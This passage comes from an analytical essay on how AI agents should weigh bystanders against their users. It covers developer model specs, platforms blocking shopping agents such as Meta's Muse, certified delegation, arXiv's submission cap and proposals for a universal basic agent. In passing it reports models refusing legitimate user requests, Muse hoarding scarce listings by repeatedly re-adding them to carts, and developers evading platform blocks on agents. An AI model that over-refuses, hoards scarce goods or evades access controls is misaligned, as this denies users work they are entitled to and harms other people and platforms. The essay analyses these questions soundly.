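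Supporters of loyalty can reply that someone has to decide what society's interests are. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want its models to judge every instruction by the good of society, because they would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. A developer that trained the same view of the public good into millions of assistants would also gain a lot of influence over how people treat each other. Gabriel and colleagues partly agree, since they count sacrificing a user to society as misalignment too.

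So both sides accept some limits on loyalty and some on altruism. Even Li and Shi's test counts it as a failure if an agent names other witnesses to an incident when someone asks who saw it. The two sides disagree mainly about legal actions that benefit the user and harm somebody else, where it matters whether that person can refuse. A car buyer can refuse however hard a loyal agent bargains, and can send an agent too. A bystander usually can't refuse and has nobody to speak for them, so the case for giving other people some weight is much stronger for the room calendar than for the car.

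### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the company uses in training, draws a similar line between bargaining and harm. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation "but without representing their interests". It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests Claude should give weight to. It also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

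Beyond the exception for illegal acts, the constitution asks Claude to take care before helping people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". The weight of a harm depends on factors such as its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects and whether they consented. The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, and treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm it helps someone else cause.

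By that standard, the manager's scheduling assistant needs to justify reserving every good room, since the manager asked for convenient meetings and the reservations were the assistant's own idea. But each reservation is minor and easy to reverse, so an assistant that weighs one action at a time could approve them all without considering their combined effect.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A separate value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of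 those affected and following relevant social norms. These would seem to include a norm against booking more meeting rooms than the user needs.

However, users may be able to switch some of this off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users can't change, to the user level, which they can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. An override is reasonable when it affects only the user, such as someone who doesn't mind a messy folder. But bystanders have no say in whether a user overrides a default that protects them.

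The older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) helps explain how this could happen. It illustrates misaligned goals with an assistant that is told to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. The user bears that harm and is also the right person to decide which precautions are worth the trouble. But a manager who says "book every room and don't worry about the others" is deciding for other people. OpenAI's models still have fixed limits on serious harm, but a shortage of meeting rooms is unlikely to be serious enough to trigger them. The new version also includes a value of facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. If "people" includes those the assistant doesn't serve, this value is close to protecting a bystander's empowerment.

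Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would protect other fans if a user's agent ran into a ticket limit, but it wouldn't protect the manager's colleagues, because the office lets anyone reserve any free room. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

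None of these approaches sets a numerical weight for bystanders. Anthropic asks for judgment, which can adapt to unusual cases but makes it hard for a bystander to predict what an assistant will do or to show that it acted wrongly. The documents also describe intended rather than actual behavior. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

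### Would users choose a selfish assistant?

A developer might accept all of this and still worry about losing customers. If one company's assistant leaves the good room for a colleague and a competitor's assistant would take it, the manager may switch to the competitor. The manager's colleagues then miss out on the room anyway, and the first company loses a subscriber.

Surveys about self-driving cars suggest that the worry is realistic. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that 76 percent of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People liked the idea of others buying such cars, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others. People may be more generous about meeting rooms because no lives are at stake, but a user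 faces the choice about rooms every week and will probably never be in a fatal crash.

Users also probably wouldn't notice if their assistant were slightly considerate of bystanders. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair, which Liu cites as a reason to measure agents' conduct objectively. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, more people wanted to keep the advisor than the delegate, although groups had gained more with the delegate, so people don't choose assistants on results alone.

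But a developer shouldn't rely on users' ignorance, because competitors can run tests and advertise the results. Concealment would also conflict with the honesty that developers promise. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is holding back. An assistant that deliberately chose the smaller room would have to tell the manager, who could then overrule it or switch to another assistant.

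The objection is stronger the more a user loses when the assistant considers other people. If the assistant protects others only when its user loses little or nothing, the user has almost no reason to leave. In the example with the box, the user gives up a fifth of the possible gain with a weight of 0.2 and half with equal weights. Users will probably be more annoyed when the assistant shows consideration by refusing requests. Li and Shi found that three of the 13 models they tested failed in more than half of cases, mostly by refusing legitimate requests from their own users. When they tried to improve models through prompts and training, they reduced either leaks or refusals but made the other worse. A developer who adds concern for bystanders clumsily could get more refusals without much benefit to anyone.

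Whoever chooses the assistant sometimes cares about bystanders too. An employer that buys scheduling software for the whole office pays both the manager and the colleagues, and loses money when a team can't meet. It therefore has good reason to choose a product that gives weight to the colleagues' interests, even if the manager would prefer one that doesn't. A user may also benefit from an assistant's good reputation if a restaurant accepts its bookings and turns other assistants away. Neither reason applies to someone who uses a personal subscription to book a popular class, because that person will probably never meet whoever missed out.

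## Rules for the shared environment

Suppose ten managers share a floor with ten meeting rooms, and each manager's assistant holds one room as a spare. A spare is worth 1 to the manager, but if left free it would be worth 3 to someone who needed a room at short notice. If one assistant releases its spare for others to use, another assistant may take it within a second. The first assistant's manager then loses 1, and the people who need a room are no better off.

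A rule against holding rooms without a scheduled meeting would work better, because no assistant could take a room that another released. If the managers need rooms at short notice equally often, each gives up 1 and gets back 3 on average. Users couldn't switch to a more selfish assistant, since every assistant would have to follow the rule. An assistant that follows it also isn't putting someone else's interests above its user's.

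The rule is harder on a manager whose clients often arrive unannounced than on the others. It also needs someone who has authority over the rooms and can see who is breaking it. An office has such a person, but a website's owner, despite having authority over the site, often can't tell an agent from a human visitor.

### Keeping agents out

Some online stores exclude outside agents. eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" that place orders without human review, but until recently Meta's Muse could browse the listings. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale. After several weeks, the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. On November 12, access was inconsistent, and Muse sometimes sent people to other websites that copied eBay's listings. A spokesperson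 said that eBay had no blanket ban. It permits AI search and some navigation by agents, but blocks unauthorized scraping, including the collection of data to train models. The company didn't explain why Muse lost access.

Amazon blocks outside agents from both browsing and buying, according to Apetrei. Target lets them browse in some cases, while Shopify has opened a catalog of a billion listings to them.

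Amazon's written terms are milder than this. According to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record of the terms in August 2026 by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, an agent must give its name in every request and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. It must not imitate human typing or get around tests designed to keep software out. But even an agent that meets all these conditions must stay away if Amazon asks it to. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse entirely and then blocked the agent in September, citing security, privacy and transparency.

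Amazon has had less success in court. In March 2026, a judge barred Perplexity, an AI company, from sending the agent in its Comet browser into customers' Amazon accounts. A federal appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. The judges therefore found that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking laws it had used. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

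The ruling doesn't give agents a right to access Amazon. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers, and Amazon can still bring other kinds of claim. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) comments on a footnote in which the judges note that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Shoppers could then bear the legal risk, since they are the ones who accept the terms.

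### Protecting shoppers or protecting sales

Amazon also has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is talking about competitors when he calls outside agents "not great" (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). *Amazon’s fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) presents the dispute as one over who owns the relationship with the customer. Meta has a commercial interest too, because it plans to earn fees from Muse's sales.

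A platform's restriction on a shopping agent can protect other shoppers, the platform's income, or both. One way to tell which is to ask who would lose if the platform let the agent continue.

| What the agent does | Who may lose |
|---|---|
| Keeps a secondhand bag in its user's cart for days | Other shoppers, who can't buy it |
| Orders a one-off item as soon as it appears | Slower shoppers |
| Sends thousands of page requests | Other shoppers if the site slows down, and the platform, which pays for the servers |
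| Compiles a daily list of watches for sale | The platform, if the user sees fewer advertisements |
| Finds the same item cheaper elsewhere | The platform and its seller |

In October, The Verge found that Muse could do something close to the first case. Muse could hold listings on The RealReal, a site for secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The RealReal then updated its bot controls. A limit on how long anyone can hold an item would protect other shoppers from this and still let agents browse.

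eBay's requirement for human review also seems to protect other shoppers, at least for one-off items, because it takes away some of an agent's speed. The blocked watch digest is harder to defend on these grounds, since one person's list takes nothing from anyone else. eBay may have been worried about its servers or about Meta using its data, but it hasn't said so.

In the Perplexity case, Amazon's evidence of harm was mostly about the agent's own users. Amazon argued that the agent might not find them the best price or product. The judges considered this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them either. They were reviewing a temporary ban on one agent, so better evidence could still change the outcome.

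Amazon has a stronger argument for making agents identify themselves. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Amazon's position that it needs this information to make sure agents don't pose risks to its customers. If a store can't tell which visitors are agents, it can't slow down the ones that hoard items without also slowing down people. But identification also makes it easy to exclude a competitor. It would help to know whether a platform's own agent has to follow the same rules. A limit on holding items in a cart should apply to Alexa for Shopping as much as to Muse.

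In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms should be allowed to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available. They also want agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose how they treat agents. They warn that otherwise platforms will keep spending money on blocking agents, and developers will keep spending money on evading those blocks.

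Pattison and colleagues start from the view that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, since the agent needs no entitlement of its own. This is convincing for a single purchase, but less so where the effort required has limited how much people use a service, as it did with the office's meeting rooms. Pattison and colleagues say they aren't trying to balance every relevant interest.

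### Who decides whether an agent may enter

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares what happens when the platform controls access and when the user does. It defines a *delegation right* as an account holder's authority to let software do what the account already permits. The user can withdraw it at any time, and it doesn't let the agent do anything the user couldn't do by hand.

In one economic model, a user, the developer of an agent and a platform each have to invest before knowing how they will divide the gains. For example, the user sets up instructions, the developer adapts the agent to the site and the platform builds its security. No contract can cover everything that might happen later, so the result depends on who can refuse access once the others have invested.

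In a simplified example with invented figures, an agent that manages a user's orders is worth 10 to the user and costs the user and the developer 6 to set up. It also does 5 worth of harm to other people, for instance by slowing the site or exposing their data, unless the user and developer spend another 2 on safeguards.

| Who controls access | What happens | User and developer | Other people | Total |
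|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Nobody sets up the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The user | They set it up without safeguards | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| A certification scheme | They set it up with safeguards | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the platform controls access, it can wait until the agent is ready and then demand half of the 10. The user and developer would be left with 5, which doesn't cover the 6 they spent. They can foresee this, so they never start. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

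If the user is in control, the platform can't make this threat, so the developer builds the agent. But the user and developer have no reason to spend 2 to prevent a loss of 5 that falls on others. The slower site and the exposed data are externalities, and a stronger right of access for the user doesn't make anyone pay for them.

Zhang and Xu prefer *certified delegation*, in which a platform must admit agents that meet a set standard and may refuse the rest. The standard would include rules on the user's authorization, limits on requests, data collection and records for auditors. Certification isn't always the best choice. If the harm in the example were 1 instead of 5, user control would produce a total of 3 and certification only 2, because the safeguards would remove more value than the harm they prevented. Zhang and Xu also find that platform control works better where privacy, security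 or harm to third parties matters most. Their simulations use assumed values, so the results can't show which arrangement would suit Amazon or eBay.

Certification also may not protect people's access when the thing they want is scarce. A thousand certified agents could each respect the limit on requests and together still take every appointment at a clinic, leaving none for a patient without an agent. Platform control doesn't necessarily help this patient either, because a business that fills all its places may not care who gets them. To protect the patient, the clinic would have to cap the number of appointments per person or change how it allocates them.

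### Two papers a month

arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, set a limit of this kind on October 1, 2026. Each submitter may now post two papers a month. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". As with job applications, no single paper pushes out another, but somebody has to check them all.

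*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. They grew 4.4 percent in a month, compared with the roughly 3 percent a month needed to double in two years. The total might have been even higher without the cap, so one month's figure doesn't show that the cap failed.

A cap on each person's papers may not stop the total from growing. Suppose 950 researchers each post one paper a month and another 50 each post five, for a total of 1,200. A monthly cap of two per person reduces this to 1,050. If AI then helps 200 of the first group write a second paper each month, the total rises to 1,250, even though everyone is within the limit.

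A flat cap also applies regardless of quality. It doesn't affect someone who posts two thin papers every month, but it forces someone who finishes three substantial papers at once to hold one back. The delay could matter a lot to a young researcher who is applying for jobs or racing another group to a result. Since the cap applies to submitters, ten co-authors could take turns submitting and post 20 papers a month, but a researcher who works alone could post only two. Labs where one person submits everybody's work would have to reorganize.

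The cap gives authors a reason to combine several thin results into one better paper, and unlike a fee, it doesn't favor people with money. Exemptions for good work would be fairer, but deciding who deserves them would take up moderators' time, which the cap is meant to save.

### Changing which agents people choose

A cap limits what people do with their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose intervening earlier, when people choose which agent to use. Each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, so the choice is a game. A *mediator*, such as the platform where the agents will meet, can change that game. By contrast, the team lead and the checkout block in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues acted on agents that were already carrying out their tasks.

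In one example, two parties send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards that party. Each cell shows the first party's gain and then the second's, after costs.

| Second party's choice | First party uses the expensive model | First party uses the cheap model |
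|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive model with the tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with the tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party does better with the cheap model whatever the second does. The second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. So they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would be better off if they both used expensive models without the tool, but either could then gain by switching.

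If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but the first gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. Their total of 8.47 is the highest in the table. With the tool allowed, the second party got 0.05 more and the first got 0.72 less.

The second party is slightly worse off under the ban, so it has a reason to oppose it. If the first party paid it 0.30, they would have 4.32 and 4.15, and both would be better off than before the ban. A real platform would also have to consider people the tool helps, such as a buyer who doesn't know what a fair price is. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that banning legitimate tools can hold back innovation or encourage people to evade the rules.

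A mediator can sometimes use a promise instead of a ban. In another example, two agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. If both use ordinary language, the first gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both use the format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises 8 to any agent that chooses ordinary language when the other chooses the format. Ordinary language is then better for each agent whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. To treat them more equally, the mediator could instead toss a coin to pick one of the two options and recommend it to both. Each would gain 4 on average, and neither could do better by ignoring the advice.

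Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of bargaining between 13 language models, all now old. When they restricted both sides to Google's Gemini models, the total gain rose by 11 percent. But they had to exclude one Gemini model, because otherwise both sides might have settled on it and done worse than with no restriction. Offering vouchers to parties that followed a recommended pairing raised the total gain by 30 percent, and the vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original total.

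A mediator therefore needs to know a lot about what each choice will lead to. It may also have its own interests, since a platform that sells a family of models would profit from concluding that everybody should use them. The totals include only the two negotiating parties. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest adding affected outsiders to the game as players, but the mediator would first have to find out who they are and what they could lose.

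### A basic agent for everyone

Another approach is to give agents to the people who lack them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines the differences in power and outcomes that arise when some people have better access to agents than others. It distinguishes three aspects of access: the availability, quality and quantity of agents.

Availability depends on whether a person can get an agent and whether they can use it, given its price, its languages and their own skills. OpenAI's $20 plan made Dots available to more people, but not to those who can't afford it or don't know how to give an agent instructions.

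An agent's quality includes how well it reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which other systems it can use, and how it tends to behave, such as how hard it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to other systems to matter most. Platform restrictions therefore affect inequality too. If a large store admits only its own agent, every other agent becomes less useful.

Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, especially if they differ from one another. Extra copies of the same agent add less and less. Sharp and colleagues argue that this makes agents unlike earlier technology, because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Agents also compete with each other directly. Unlike a faster word processor, a neighbor's faster booking agent might take an appointment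 that someone else wanted.

One proposal they discuss is *universal basic agency*, under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had more powerful ones. They present it as an idea for research and leave open whether governments should provide the agent or subsidize private services. They warn that if a government relied on a single provider, people could find it hard to leave and competition could suffer. Limiting the most powerful agents, they add, could hold back innovation.

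The case for a basic agent is strongest where one person's success doesn't reduce another's. For example, it could help someone claim a benefit they are entitled to or challenge a mistake on a bill. Sharp and colleagues point out that paperwork is hardest on people with low incomes, who would gain the most from this help. A basic agent could also help a customer facing a company that already has a good agent.

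A free basic agent helps much less when people compete for a fixed number of places. If both people in the earlier clinic game get one, they again have equal chances. But once a company sells a faster agent for 3, both buy it to keep up, and each is left with 2 instead of 5. The public has then paid for two basic agents that nobody uses, and a third person who can afford only the basic agent gets nothing.

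A lottery with one verified entry per patient would stop this race, and the basic agent would be good enough to submit that entry. Public money for basic agents would therefore achieve more in places that no longer reward speed or multiple entries.

People may still need a basic agent if they can't get a service without one. Sharp and colleagues consider availability especially important where agents become the gateway to services. If a clinic accepted requests only from agents, even a slow agent would give a patient some chance of an appointment. But people with few other resources are likely to depend most on their agents, so they would suffer most when those agents failed. The clinic could avoid this by continuing to answer the phone and keeping some appointments for callers.
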